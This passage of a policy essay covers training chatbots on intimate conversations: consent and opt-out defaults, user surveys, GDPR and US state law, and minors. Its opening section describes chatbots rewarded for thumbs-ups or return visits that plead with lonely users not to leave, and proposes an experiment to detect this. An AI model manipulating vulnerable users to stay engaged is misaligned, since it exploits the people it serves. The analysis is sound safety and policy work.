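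This is a good argument for training on some intimate conversations with careful ratings, but a much weaker one for rewarding thumbs-ups or return visits in them. On the current evidence, what a provider rewards probably matters more than whether the conversations are intimate. Intimate conversations make a bad reward more dangerous, though, because they contain cues a model could use to identify vulnerable users.

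### An experiment that would decide the matter

None of these studies compares otherwise identical models trained with and without intimate chats, and no such comparison seems to have been published. A provider could run one fairly cheaply, because it would only need to fine-tune models, not pretrain them.

It would start with a single model that had never been trained on consumer chats, and two equally large sets of conversations from volunteers, one intimate and one routine. The sets should match in length and in which chatbot wrote the replies. The provider would then fine-tune copies of the model on each set in five ways:

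- imitating the original replies
- imitating replies rewritten in a neutral style
- rewarding users' thumbs-ups
- rewarding longer conversations or return visits
- rewarding replies that clinicians rate highly

An untouched copy for comparison brings the total to 11 versions. The provider should repeat each kind of training several times, because two runs on the same data can produce somewhat different models. Every version should use the same system prompt, so that persona instructions can't cause differences between them.

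Each version would then go through simulated goodbyes and long conversations like those in *CoMPASS*, and judges who don't know how it was trained would rate its responses. Half of the simulated users should be lonely, because a test on typical users could miss pleas aimed only at lonely ones. If a model begged only the loneliest 2% of users to stay, and did so half the time, such a test would find pleas in just 1% of goodbyes, and researchers might dismiss them as noise.

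Researchers could test the most promising versions in a month-long trial with adult volunteers, close monitoring and a rule for stopping early. They would need to measure the users' behaviour as well as the chatbot's. They could follow *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations, which treats attachment as more severe when users express it often or at a vulnerable moment, and less severe when they keep up other relationships.

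Comparing the intimate and routine sets under the same kind of training would show whether intimate data itself matters. If pleas to stay became more common only when the provider rewarded thumbs-ups or return visits, the provider could fix the problem by changing the reward. If they became more common even when training used neutral replies and clinicians' ratings, that would be a strong case for keeping intimate conversations out of training.

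## Do users consent to this use in any meaningful sense?

Even if experiments showed that training on intimate conversations does no harm to later users, the people who wrote those conversations could still object that nobody had asked them. Consent can make acceptable an act that would otherwise wrong someone, as when a patient agrees to an operation. Consent is also different from legality, because a company can satisfy a legal test with a box that the user ticked without thinking.

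Suppose the new mother in the earlier example first opened ChatGPT a year before her late-night message, to get help with a cover letter. She accepted the terms without reading them and has never visited the settings page, where "Improve the model for everyone" was on by default.

### The conditions of consent

Doctors and researchers usually treat consent as valid if a person understands what they are agreeing to, can refuse without penalty, agrees to a specific use, is able to decide, and can change their mind later. Training by default complicates this, because OpenAI treats a user's silence as agreement.

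Silence can be agreement, but only if the person knows that she has a choice and that saying nothing means yes, and if objecting is easy. If the chair of a meeting asks whether anyone objects to finishing early and nobody speaks, the people in the room have agreed, but someone who had left to take a phone call has not, because she didn't know there was a question.

Understanding is the weakest part of the woman's consent. She would need to know that OpenAI may train on her chats, that contractors may read them, and that she can refuse. King and colleagues cite an estimate that people would need hundreds of hours to read the privacy policies they encounter, so she was hardly careless not to read this one. She may also wrongly assume, as Wang and colleagues note some users do, that her chats have protections like those between a therapist and a patient.

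She is in a better position to refuse, because she could turn training off and keep her chat history. Gross and van Kolfschooten argue in *Advertising to the distressed* that defaults and unequal information leave users "choiceless" about what happens to their data. They are writing about advertising, and "choiceless" is too strong for training in ChatGPT. It fits Gemini better, where users who refuse lose their saved chats. The woman may have nobody else to talk to at one in the morning, but that pressures her to use the chatbot, not to leave training on.

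The user's agreement was not specific. One setting covers her conversations about both her cover letter and her depression, and she accepted the terms before she had a baby and became depressed. A broad permission can still be valid, as when a patient lets a hospital keep tissue for unspecified future research, but the patient has to know how broad it is.

Depression does not usually take away an adult's ability to decide, and it would be insulting to treat everyone who mentions it as incompetent. But although the woman had a clear head when she accepted the terms, she could not know what she would later confide. When she confides it, she knows what is at stake but is too exhausted and upset to weigh the disclosure well.

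A user can opt out of training in a few seconds, but only for later conversations. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024), which concerns messaging services that add AI features, recommends telling users clearly that data a company has already used for training "will remain in their models".

### What users know

Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues (2025), in *Hoovered up as a data point*, surveyed 211 British adults who used chatbots at least monthly. Only 28.9% knew they could opt out of training, and 7.1% had done so. If everyone who opted out knew about the option, about 22% of users knew about it and left training on. Leaving it on could count as agreement only for this group, which is less than a quarter of those who had not opted out.

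Some respondents may have misunderstood what opting out does. Among all respondents, 36% thought it would also remove what a model had already learned from their data, and another 10% thought it would have no effect. One participant complained, "you're not sure what you're even being asked permission for".

A larger survey found even less awareness of the opt-out. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) reports a mid-2024 survey of 906 British adults who used chatbots at least weekly. Only 14.1% knew that they could opt out, and 53.8% did not know that companies could use their messages to improve a model, whereas 75.8% of the people in Malki's survey had already heard of such training. Part of the gap is probably due to the questions, because Malki's team defined training at the start, and people recognize a practice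 more easily once someone has described it. Both surveys predate the news about Project Lily, so awareness may have grown since.

### What users want

Malki's survey also contains good evidence for the companies. Respondents rated ten privacy scenarios, and training on chats worried them least, with 74% slightly concerned or not concerned at all. A provider could reasonably infer that most users would not mind.

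They were more concerned when the scenario spelled out a consequence. Only 9% were quite or very concerned about training, but 30% were that concerned about information staying in a model after the user had deleted the original. The training scenario also did not mention intimate subjects. People were less accepting of training in an older American survey that did. Consumer Reports' *A.I. Chatbots* (2024) reports that 29% of 2,070 adults surveyed nationally in November 2023 thought it acceptable for chatbot companies to train on users' health information. Most Americans had little experience of chatbots then, so the figure is a poor guide to opinion today.

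*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether asking for consent affects how appropriate people find the sharing of chats. In the study, 300 American ChatGPT users each read 30 short scenarios in which an organization received a user's chats, and rated how appropriate each was from 0 to 100. The recipient, the purpose and the topic of the chats varied at random, as did whether the user was asked for consent, only informed, or told nothing.

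Not informing the user lowered the rating by about 4 points compared with asking her. Informing her without asking scored about as well as asking. Neither the subject of the chats nor the purpose made a detectable difference, even when the subject was health or relationships or the purpose was training future models.

Respondents disliked the sharing whatever the procedure. Even when a hospital received anonymized chats and users had been asked for consent, the estimated rating was only 41, below the neutral point of 50. The results are therefore weak evidence that users want to know what happens but don't much care whether anyone asks them. The scenarios also concerned passing chats to another organization, which many people may mind more than a provider's own training, and they did not specify whether the user had said yes.

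### How defaults and wording affect the choice

For *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) watched ten computer science students use an imitation of ChatGPT for tasks such as searching a housing contract. The materials contained invented personal details, and the researchers did not tell the students that the study was about privacy. In the first session, nobody looked for the training setting, although it was in the same place as in the real product.

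In the second session, a panel appeared whenever a student tried to send certain personal details. It offered to disguise the details and included a shortcut to the training setting. Four of the ten students opted out, compared with none in the first session. Practice may have contributed, since every student had the panel second, and ten computer science students are not typical users. Still, the increase is large, and the only change to the setting was that students could now see it.

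One student said, "I would opt out of this", but decided to keep sharing after reading a description consistent with ChatGPT's own. This is only one person, who may have found a good reason to share. No published experiment appears to compare the label "Improve the model for everyone" with a plainer one such as "Train on my conversations", though OpenAI could run such an experiment quickly.

Screen layout can also matter. When Anthropic switched to an opt-out, its pop-up had a prominent black "Accept" button and only a small training switch, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic uses a questionable dark pattern to obtain user consent*. A dark pattern is a design that steers people towards a choice they might not otherwise make. Experiments with cookie banners suggest that hiding the alternatives behind an extra click changes more decisions than colours or button order. If the same holds for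 chatbots, ChatGPT's setting, which is on a page most people never open, may steer users more strongly than Anthropic's pop-up did.

Defaults can also produce refusals. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) examined how websites opt out of having their pages used for AI training. On lists of Czech and Slovak sites, about three-quarters of the opt-outs came from one platform's default, not the site owners' decisions. By the same reasoning, if few users opted in to training, that would not prove that the rest object.

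### What a better notice would not solve

A provider could fix much of this with a clear screen and a neutral question, but the woman would still have trouble foreseeing what her words reveal. Wang and colleagues distinguish disclosure, which is what a user communicates, from exposure, which is what a system can recover from it. She knows that she mentioned night shifts, but not what a model could infer by combining that with her vocabulary and the hour she wrote. OpenAI could not give her a complete list of possible inferences either, because they depend partly on models that do not exist yet. In a 2014 essay on big data, Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum wrote that a company can use data from the few people who consent to learn how to infer the same facts about everyone else.

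Her husband Mark never agreed to anything, and neither did the baby, whose history includes his mother's depression. People have always talked about their families to friends and doctors without asking permission, and a rule against it would leave many people without help. But training on the conversation is a further use that does nothing to help her that night, and her consent cannot settle whether it is fair to Mark. OpenAI could not ask him without revealing her secret.

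Users do not reliably protect the people they write about. One of Nezhad's students admitted she was less careful with other people's contact details than with her own, "which is not good". Another was more relaxed about his own details than about other people's. A chatbot that is better at getting users to talk about their marriages also collects more information about their spouses, who may never have used it.

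A notice also cannot make training reversible. Most decisions about data become easier to correct as people learn more, but a user may not learn what she agreed to until a model has been trained on her conversations.

### Two criticisms of consent

Tran and colleagues designed their scenarios around contextual integrity, a theory that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. It defines privacy as information moving in ways that fit the norms of the setting where people shared it. Whether a transfer fits those norms depends on what the information is, whom it concerns, who sends it, who receives it, and on what terms. The table applies these criteria to the woman's depression.

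| | A therapist consults a supervisor | A provider trains on a chat |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Her depression and her marriage | The same |
| People concerned | Her, her husband and baby | The same |
| Sender | The therapist | The provider |
| Recipient | One professional | The training system, perhaps reviewers, and users of the model if it memorizes her words |
| Terms | In confidence, to help her | To improve a product, unless she has opted out |

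The information is equally sensitive in both columns, and she might not know about either use. Only the second looks like a breach, because the recipients and terms no longer fit her reason for confiding. Ticking a box does not fix that mismatch. Nissenbaum also pointed out in 2011 that a notice cannot include the details that matter and still be short enough to read.

The theory is harder to apply to chatbots than the table suggests, because nobody has settled which norms they fall under. A user might think of ChatGPT as a therapist, a diary or a search engine, and each has different rules. Nissenbaum also allows a new use that breaks existing norms if it serves the purposes of the setting better, so a provider could argue that training helps it support depressed people. The provider would have to show that training does this, and its usual phrase, "improve the model", is not evidence of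 that.

Daniel Solove, a law professor at George Washington University, argued against relying on individual choices to protect privacy in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013). He argued that people are poorly informed and make predictable mistakes, but that better education would not solve the problem, because even a rational, well-informed person could not manage her privacy this way. Too many companies hold data about her, and harm often comes from combining pieces of data that seemed harmless when she gave them up.

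Solove also rejects the common inference that people who say they value privacy but do little to protect it don't really care. Gumusel, Yan and Otenen found in *From Awareness to Practice* that 41% of 267 American chatbot users said they were likely to review or adjust their privacy settings after a conversation, which seems at odds with Malki's 7%. The samples and questions differ, and Gumusel's team recruited partly through social media and friends. But if people have never heard of a setting, their failure to change it doesn't show how much they value privacy.

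*Murky Consent* (Solove, 2024) proposes treating most privacy consent as doubtful, so that it gives a company only weak and limited permission. The company would still have to respect people's reasonable expectations, avoid unreasonable risks and act loyally towards them. Solove would not abolish consent, because forbidding everything people have not fully understood would be paternalistic and would block many useful services. Under his approach, the terms the woman accepted would allow OpenAI to answer her and perhaps fix faults, but would not by themselves justify everything its policy permits.

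### The case for training by default

A defender of training by default could argue that anyone can find the opt-out setting and that ChatGPT users lose nothing by using it. Adults manage harder choices every day, and it is condescending to assume that distressed people cannot manage this one. The risk of a leak is also very small for someone who confides only once.

Everyone benefits from this training. The woman gets a better answer because earlier users' conversations helped train the model, so it seems fair that hers should help the next person. Anthropic makes a similar argument about safety. *Anthropic users face a new choice* quotes the company telling users that shared chats will make its detection of harmful content more accurate and "less likely to flag harmless conversations". That would help people who mention self-harm and want to keep talking.

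Asking users to opt in would probably miss the people who are most ashamed, so a model might learn how confident, talkative people describe depression and misinterpret everyone else. Similarly, several countries presume consent to organ donation because fewer people sign up than are willing to donate.

These arguments have force, and the fairness argument is probably the best, but the scheme's burdens are not shared evenly. In Malki's survey, people who used several chatbots, or used them for work, were much more likely to have opted out, though only 15 people had done so, so the estimate is uncertain. The scheme may therefore rely most on data from inexperienced users, while those who understand it benefit and withhold their own chats. Organ donation also differs in that governments advertise the default, the donor is dead, and no company acquires the organs to build a product.

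The argument that training does no harm if nothing leaks is weaker for intimate chats. The Crisis Text Line dispute showed that people can object to how a company uses such messages even without a leak. Nobody has published a measurement of how much worse a chatbot becomes if its maker leaves out the intimate conversations of people who never agreed to their use. The case for training by default is reasonable for chats about recipes and spreadsheets, but for confessions it depends on a benefit that providers have not demonstrated and on users not objecting, mostly because they don't know about the training.

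### Alternatives to a default

The simplest change is to make training opt-in. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* recommends this for messaging services, with companies asking again after a reasonable period. Many willing people would be left out because they never change the default, which is also why unwilling people are included now. But leaving out a willing person is the less serious mistake, because a provider can add her conversations later if she agrees, whereas it cannot reliably remove an unwilling person's conversations from a finished model.

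Opt-in would still cover every subject at once. Participants in *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023), an early interview study of ChatGPT users, expected to be able to choose for individual conversations, somewhat like a browser's private mode. Nezhad's panel suggests that people use such a choice when they are offered it as they disclose something. But having the choice could also make people less guarded. After one student opted out and turned off memory, he stopped disguising personal details because he trusted the company's promise.

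Interrupting a woman who is writing about her postnatal depression at one in the morning to ask whether her words can be used for training would be unkind, and might make her close the app. A provider could ask a few days later, show her the conversation, and keep it out of training unless she says yes. By then she would know what she had written and would probably be calmer. The request would have to be discreet, because her husband might see a notification about "your conversation on postnatal depression" on her phone.

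Excluding sensitive subjects by default would spare her the question and protect Mark too. Suppose that 20 conversations in every 1,000 are intimate, and that software catches 18 of them and wrongly flags 49 of the other 980. The provider would lose about 7% of its data, and the intimate share would fall from 2% to about 0.2%. These numbers are invented, and real software might do worse on disclosures that contain no obvious keywords. But routine conversations are plentiful, so the provider can tolerate many false alarms.

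A provider could get the intimate conversations it needs from donors, with or without payment. In Tran's survey, people offered a $200-a-month subscription rated their willingness to share their chatbot history at 61 out of 100 on average, compared with 25 for their email. Payment would attract people who need money, and some would sell conversations they would rather keep private. A provider could reduce this risk by paying modestly, letting donors delete passages about other people, and waiting a month before training so that donors could withdraw. Donors would know what a conversation contained when they decided to share it, which is far closer to real consent than accepting terms a year in advance.

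Other remedies do not rely on permission. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, studied opt-outs from data sharing at 38 companies, including AI firms, according to Gizmodo's *The Dark Patterns Keeping You From Opting Out of Data Sharing*. EPIC's *Good Luck Opting Out* calls for strong limits on the data companies collect and use, in place of notices and choices. A strict limit would rule out training on the woman's message, because OpenAI can answer her without training on it, though a looser limit might allow it as part of improving the service.

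One of Solove's proposals is a duty of loyalty, which would require the provider to put users' interests ahead of its own when the two conflict. Therapists and lawyers already have duties of this kind. Jennifer King, who led the six-company policy study, told a congressional subcommittee in November 2025 that general-purpose chatbots have "no fiduciary or professional responsibility" to put users' interests first, as Christakis reports. A loyal provider could not reward a model for keeping lonely users online, even if they had agreed to training, and it would owe some care to the woman who never opened her settings. But the duty would not let her decide whether her message is used. The provider could sincerely conclude that training on it would help other mothers, and she might still object.

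## What does the law require for adults' sensitive data?

Companies can legally use data in some ways that nobody meaningfully agreed to, and people's acceptance of a company's terms doesn't always make a use legal. In the EU, a company needs a legal justification for anything it does with personal data. In the United States, a company can mostly use data as it likes unless a specific law forbids the use or the company has promised not to.

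### Two tests for one message

Suppose a man in Lyon types this message to a chatbot: *I was diagnosed with bipolar disorder last month, and I've been sleeping with my colleague Anna. My wife doesn't know about either.* The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), covers the message because the provider can link it to his account.

Under Article 6, the provider needs one of six lawful bases: consent, a contract with him, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, or legitimate interests. A contract probably covers answering him. It is a poor fit for training, because the chatbot can answer him without training on his data. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, notes that providers often rely on legitimate interests for training, although the legal position is disputed. This basis lets a company use data without consent if it needs the data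 for a genuine purpose and the person's interests and rights do not outweigh that purpose.

Article 9 adds a requirement for special category data, which includes data on health, sex life and sexual orientation. A company may not use such data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent, medical care, or the person having plainly made the data public. Legitimate interests are not among the exceptions. A company that relies on legitimate interests normally weighs them against the person's interests itself and defends the result if challenged, but for special category data, EU lawmakers did most of the weighing in advance and listed the few uses they would accept. Guidance from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, therefore requires a company relying on legitimate interests for such data to satisfy both Article 6 and Article 9,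 as Korff (2024) stresses.

The diagnosis in the man's message is health data, and the affair is data about his sex life and Anna's. Article 9 applies to both, even if the provider treats the message as ordinary text. In a 2023 case involving Meta, the EU's Court of Justice held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, the prohibition covers the whole set, even if only one item is sensitive. The prohibition applies whether or not the company was looking for sensitive data.

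That leaves explicit consent as the most realistic exception for training. A setting that was on by default does not provide it, because the same court ruled in 2019 that a pre-ticked box is not even ordinary consent. Even if the man did agree, he could not consent for Anna.

Read strictly, Article 9 would arguably require the provider to get explicit consent even to answer a user's sensitive messages, because a contract isn't among its exceptions. Courts may be reluctant to accept a reading that makes so much ordinary chatbot use unlawful. In May 2025, a court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts, though some were bound to contain sensitive data. That ruling was preliminary and depended partly on the posts being public, so a provider would have a much weaker case for training on private confessions to a chatbot.

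### What regulators have said about AI models

The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) sets out how to apply the legitimate interests test to AI. The company's interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real, and developing a chatbot to assist users can qualify. The company must also have no less intrusive way to achieve its purpose, and the person's interests must not override the company's. Whether they do depends partly on whether the person could reasonably expect this use of their data.

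Training on the man's message could fail this test even before anyone considers Article 9. The provider would have to explain why donated or synthetic conversations would not be enough. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) cover a different source of training data, but they suggest considering synthetic data before collecting any personal data. The provider would also have trouble arguing that the man expected his message to be used for training, because most users in Malki's survey did not know they could opt out. A provider could easily pass the test for conversations about recipes and still fail it for intimate ones.

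The EDPB's Opinion does not cover special category data, so it does not resolve the Article 9 problem, according to A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development*.

It does address whether a trained model contains personal data. A model counts as anonymous only if two likelihoods are both insignificant: that someone could extract data about the people in its training set, and that queries would produce such data, even by accident. Given the evidence on memorization, a model fine-tuned on a small set of intimate conversations would have trouble meeting this standard. A very large model might not store the man's message, but it would still have to meet the standard for everyone else in the data.

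If a company trains a model unlawfully and the model still contains personal data, regulators decide case by case whether the company may keep using it, and can even order the model's erasure. If the company can show that the model is anonymous, the EDPB considers that the GDPR does not apply to running it, so the earlier breach should not affect its later use. A company could therefore pay a fine for training on the man's message and keep the improved chatbot.

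### Pseudonymised data and the duty to name recipients

Many providers replace names with codes or remove them before passing conversations to contractors. In September 2025, the Court of Justice ruled on a similar practice in *EDPS v SRB*. An EU agency that deals with failing banks had collected comments from a bank's former shareholders and creditors and sent them to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names.

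The court held that whether such pseudonymised data is personal data for a recipient depends on whether that recipient has a reasonable way to identify the people. But the duty to tell people who will receive their data applies when the data is collected, and it depends on what the collector knows. The agency knew who had written the comments, so it could not avoid the duty by arguing that Deloitte didn't know.

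Constantin applies this to the contractors who read ChatGPT conversations in Project Lily. Even if a contractor doesn't know who the man in Lyon is, OpenAI knows whose account the message came from and had to tell him about such recipients when it collected the message. OpenAI may have met this requirement by listing "trusted service providers" in its notice, because the GDPR lets a company list categories of recipients there. If the man asks for access to his data, however, he can usually insist on the recipients' names, under a 2023 ruling by the same court.

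The ruling gives a provider little help with its own training, because a conversation is still personal data for the provider as long as it holds the key that connects the conversation to an account.

### The fine on OpenAI

When the Italian Garante fined Replika's maker, it left the lawfulness of training to a separate inquiry, but it had already addressed training in an earlier decision on OpenAI. On November 2, 2024, it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. It found that OpenAI had used personal data to train ChatGPT without an adequate legal basis and had not been open enough about it. According to Constantin, €9 million of the fine was for the missing legal basis. The decision also covered OpenAI's failure to report a data breach and its lack of age checks.

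The Court of Rome annulled the whole decision on March 18, 2026. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) explains that the court decided only which regulator had the power to act, one of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal. Under the GDPR, a company with a main office in the EU answers mainly to that country's regulator. Ireland's Data Protection Commission recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its European base in February 2024, nine months before the Garante issued the fine, so the case should have gone to Dublin. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), written the day after the ruling and before the court published its full reasoning in May, mistakenly described the ruling as overturning the decision's substance.

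Nobody has ruled on whether OpenAI's training was lawful, so the annulment does not clear the company, but the annulled fine is also weak authority against it. Ireland's Data Protection Commission is now responsible, at least in principle, for deciding the question. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes a supervision system based on voluntary talks with companies before they launch products. This could prevent some bad practices early, but it produces fewer public decisions that users could rely on.

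### The proposed changes to the GDPR

EU lawmakers may settle part of the dispute by changing the law. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which included a new Article 88c confirming that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop and run AI, and a new exception in Article 9 for special category data that ends up in AI training incidentally. Member states opposed Article 88c in April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. But the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that on October 21 the Council, which represents the member states, agreed a negotiating position that contains a version of the article, now called Article 88bis.

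People disagree about how much Article 88bis would change. Cornelißen reads it as writing into law what many companies already do, because they would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people affected, who could still object. The Austrian privacy group noyb argues in *AI* (2026) that the article would in practice presume that AI companies' interests outweigh those of the people affected, and that the safeguards it mentions already apply. Both agree that companies would not need consent. ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* notes that the right to object would be of little use once a provider has trained a model on the data.

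The exception for special category data is narrower and matters more for intimate disclosures. As Cornelißen describes the Council's text, the training set may contain such data only incidentally and as a residue. A company that finds such data must delete it or, if deletion is technically impossible, keep it out of the model's output and away from third parties.

A provider that chose the man's message to improve its answers about bipolar disorder could not use this exception. A provider that drew it in a random sample would have a better argument, but not a very strong one. Providers know that people confide in chatbots, and some publish estimates of how often, so they should expect to find health data in the sample. The duty to delete may also discourage providers from searching their training data for diagnoses, since those that don't search will find fewer to delete.

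White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council would keep the current definition of personal data. But a new article on pseudonymisation would add to the GDPR much of what the Court of Justice said about recipients who cannot identify anyone. Cornelißen adds that companies processing data on another's behalf would remain covered, which would probably include contractors who rate replies for a provider.

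As of December 2026, none of this is law. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, and that the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027. The Council, Parliament and Commission must then negotiate a common text. Until they finish, Articles 6 and 9 apply in their current form.

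### Promises and model deletion in the United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law, and the federal health privacy law, HIPAA, rarely covers consumer chatbots. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Chatbots as Companions* (2026) lists bills that would require labels, age checks or limits on how chatbots use people's data in replies, but Congress has not passed a general rule on training AI models.

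The main federal limit is the Federal Trade Commission's power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices. This power covers a provider's own training on chats as well as selling or sharing them, but it mostly holds companies to what they told people. If a provider clearly states that it trains on chats by default, and its opt-out works, the FTC would struggle to call that deceptive, however intimate the chats are.

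A quiet change of terms is easier to challenge. In 2004, the FTC acted against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme. The company had promised not to share customers' information, then rewrote its privacy policy and rented out data it had collected under the old one. The FTC treated it as unfair to apply the new terms to old data without consent. In February 2024, FTC staff warned that a company could likewise break the law if it started using people's data for AI training and disclosed this only through a quiet, retroactive change to its terms.

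Anthropic appears to have made its 2025 switch to an opt-out openly. Existing users had to respond to a screen about it, and the new terms covered only new or reopened chats. OpenAI's narrowed promise not to train on health conversations is harder to judge. Changing the rule for future conversations is probably lawful if users can see the change. Training on conversations held under the old promise would resemble what Gateway Learning did. There is no evidence that OpenAI has done this.

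The FTC can also make a company delete what it built with wrongly obtained data. Everalbum, a photo storage app, told users it would not apply face recognition unless they turned it on, but for most of them the feature was on by default and they could not turn it off. It also used some of their photos to train its face recognition technology. Under a 2021 settlement, Everalbum had to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos, as well as the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts.

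Ordering a company to delete a model goes further than a fine because the company loses what it gained by breaking its promises. For a large chatbot, though, deletion could be far out of proportion to the violation. If a provider had wrongly included 10,000 conversations among billions of texts, deleting the model would destroy years of work to undo a tiny influence. The FTC could instead order the company to delete only the reward model or fine-tuned version trained on those conversations and restart from an earlier copy. The company would need good records of which data went into which model. The FTC does not appear to have ordered a major provider to delete its main chatbot model.

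### State laws

Several states go beyond holding companies to their promises. The table compares four of their laws.

| Law | Data covered | Training by the provider itself | Sale and sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Consumer Privacy Act | Health, sex life, sexual orientation and other listed data | Users can limit some uses, with an exception for improving a service | Users can opt out |
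| Washington My Health My Data Act | Physical and mental health, including inferences | Needs consent unless necessary for a service the user requested | Needs separate consent to share and signed authorization to sell |
| Maryland Online Data Privacy Act | Health, sex life, sexual orientation and other listed data | Banned unless strictly necessary for a service the user requested | Sale banned; sharing must be strictly necessary |
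| Utah's mental health chatbot law | Users' messages and identifiable health information | Not restricted | Banned, with narrow exceptions |

California's right to limit the use of sensitive data has two large gaps that may leave AI training outside it. A company may still use the data to improve a service it controls, which is how providers describe training. The right also does not apply if the company collects or processes the data without the purpose of inferring characteristics about the person. OpenAI's promise not to use sensitive data for such inferences may therefore exempt the company from this rule as well as reassure users.

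Washington's 2023 health data law is much stricter. Its definition of collecting health data includes retaining, inferring or otherwise processing it, so the law covers a provider's own training. Accepting general terms of use does not count as consent. A chatbot can answer a question about bipolar disorder without later training on it, which weakens any argument that training is necessary for the service. Users can also sue under the law without waiting for a regulator. If the man lived in Seattle, the law would cover his diagnosis but probably not his affair, because the affair is not health information.

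**Maryland's** law would also cover the affair. Since April 2026, it has barred companies from using sensitive data, even with consent, except to "provide or maintain" a service. That exception is the weak point, because providers may argue that training is part of maintaining a chatbot. Courts have yet to decide how far that argument goes.

Utah's 2025 law applies only to chatbots that offer therapy or that a reasonable person would believe can provide it. A therapist character on a companion app might qualify, but ChatGPT in general use probably would not. The company may send users' messages to another firm that helps run the chatbot if both follow HIPAA-style privacy rules. It cannot use the messages to target most ads. The law gives users strong protection against data brokers, but it lets the company train its own model on their messages.

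Other states with general privacy laws mostly follow Virginia, which requires consent before a company processes sensitive data. On its face, this includes using the data for training. Virginia's health category is limited to diagnoses, however, so it would include the man's bipolar disorder but perhaps not the new mother's postnatal depression, which she has never taken to a doctor. The law also lets companies do internal research to improve their products, within limits, and providers can argue that training is such research. Connecticut chose disclosure instead, and since July 2026 has required companies covered by its privacy law to state in their privacy notices whether they use personal data to train large language models.

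JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report for Virginia's legislature, counts nearly 100 chatbot bills in more than 30 states in 2026. Sixteen of those states had passed chatbot laws by the end of July. These laws overwhelmingly address risks to users such as dependence, self-harm and delusional thinking. Such a law can require a chatbot to refer a suicidal user to a crisis line without stopping the provider from training on what the user said.

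### Detecting suicidal users without collecting health data

Some of these safety laws are in tension with the privacy laws. Since January 2026, California has required companion chatbot operators to have a protocol for responding to suicidal users. From July 2027, operators must also report how often they referred users to crisis services, and must use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal ideation. To comply, a company has to examine everyone's messages, including those of people who are not in danger, and infer something about their mental health, an inference that Washington law treats as health data.

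In *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, Wrigley and Hanson (2026) argue that the required methods barely exist outside clinics. Language models often recognize explicit statements about self-harm but miss subtler ones. A company worried about missing someone at risk may therefore collect more data and keep it longer, although privacy laws require it to limit both. Asking for consent does not solve this well, because some people who need monitoring may refuse it.

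The conflict is smaller for a live check than for training. A provider can reasonably argue that scanning a message and showing a crisis number is necessary to run a companion app safely, especially where another law requires it. It has a weaker argument for keeping the message for years to train its next classifier. But deleting every flagged message would hide the software's mistakes, as Sealed Mode might. Wrigley and Hanson suggest clearer standards, a mix of human and automated review, and legal safe harbours for companies that follow them. A safe harbour could protect detection and a short period of testing while requiring consent for any wider training.

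European law complicates even the live check. Article 9 has an exception for protecting someone's life, but only if the person is physically or legally incapable of consenting. A man who writes that he wants to die is usually still capable of consenting in the eyes of the law. The provider could ask every user in advance for explicit consent to monitoring, or rely on a national or EU law that authorizes it in the public interest. Without either, a provider that scans his messages to help him may have less legal justification than it expects.

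## What rules protect minors' conversations?

Consent is harder to rely on when the user is a child. A child too young to consent may need a parent to consent for her, and that parent may be the person she is hiding something from. Providers also often don't know which users are minors.

### How many minors confide in chatbots

JCOTS reports that in a 2025 Pew survey, 64% of American 13- to 17-year-olds said they used chatbots, and 28% said they used them almost daily. ChatGPT was the most popular, used by 59%, while 9% used Character.AI. Even if Character.AI's teenage users confide much more often, many of teenagers' intimate conversations probably still take place with general-purpose chatbots.

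In a Common Sense Media survey from the same year, 72% of teenagers had used an "AI companion", which seems to contradict this. But the Congressional Research Service notes that the term may include general-purpose chatbots that people use as companions. The survey also found that 12% of teenagers had used them for emotional or mental health support, which is the more useful figure here.

Researchers from RAND and Harvard surveyed Americans aged 12 to 21 and found that 13.1%, or about 5.4 million people, had used generative AI for mental health advice. The rate was 22.2% among those aged 18 to 21. If every year of age was equally represented, about 7% of 12- to 17-year-olds, or roughly 1.7 million minors, had done so.

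### Which providers train on minors' chats

King and colleagues concluded that four of the six companies they studied appeared to include children's chats in training. Google stated that it trained on teenagers' chats only if they opted in. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI did not state a rule, so the team inferred from their acceptance of 13-year-olds that they probably treated teenagers like adults. The inference is weakest for Amazon, because the paper's table lists it as not allowing minors to have accounts.

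OpenAI appears to train on teenagers' conversations by default. The parental controls it introduced in September 2025 let parents turn off training for a teenager's linked account, which they would not need to do if training were already off.

The table combines King and colleagues' May 2025 findings on training with JCOTS's August 2026 description of safeguards. Companies may have changed their training rules since May 2025.

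| Provider | Accounts for minors | Training on their chats | Age checks and parental controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | From 13 | Probably on by default | Estimates age from usage; gives minors a restricted version; lets parents link accounts |
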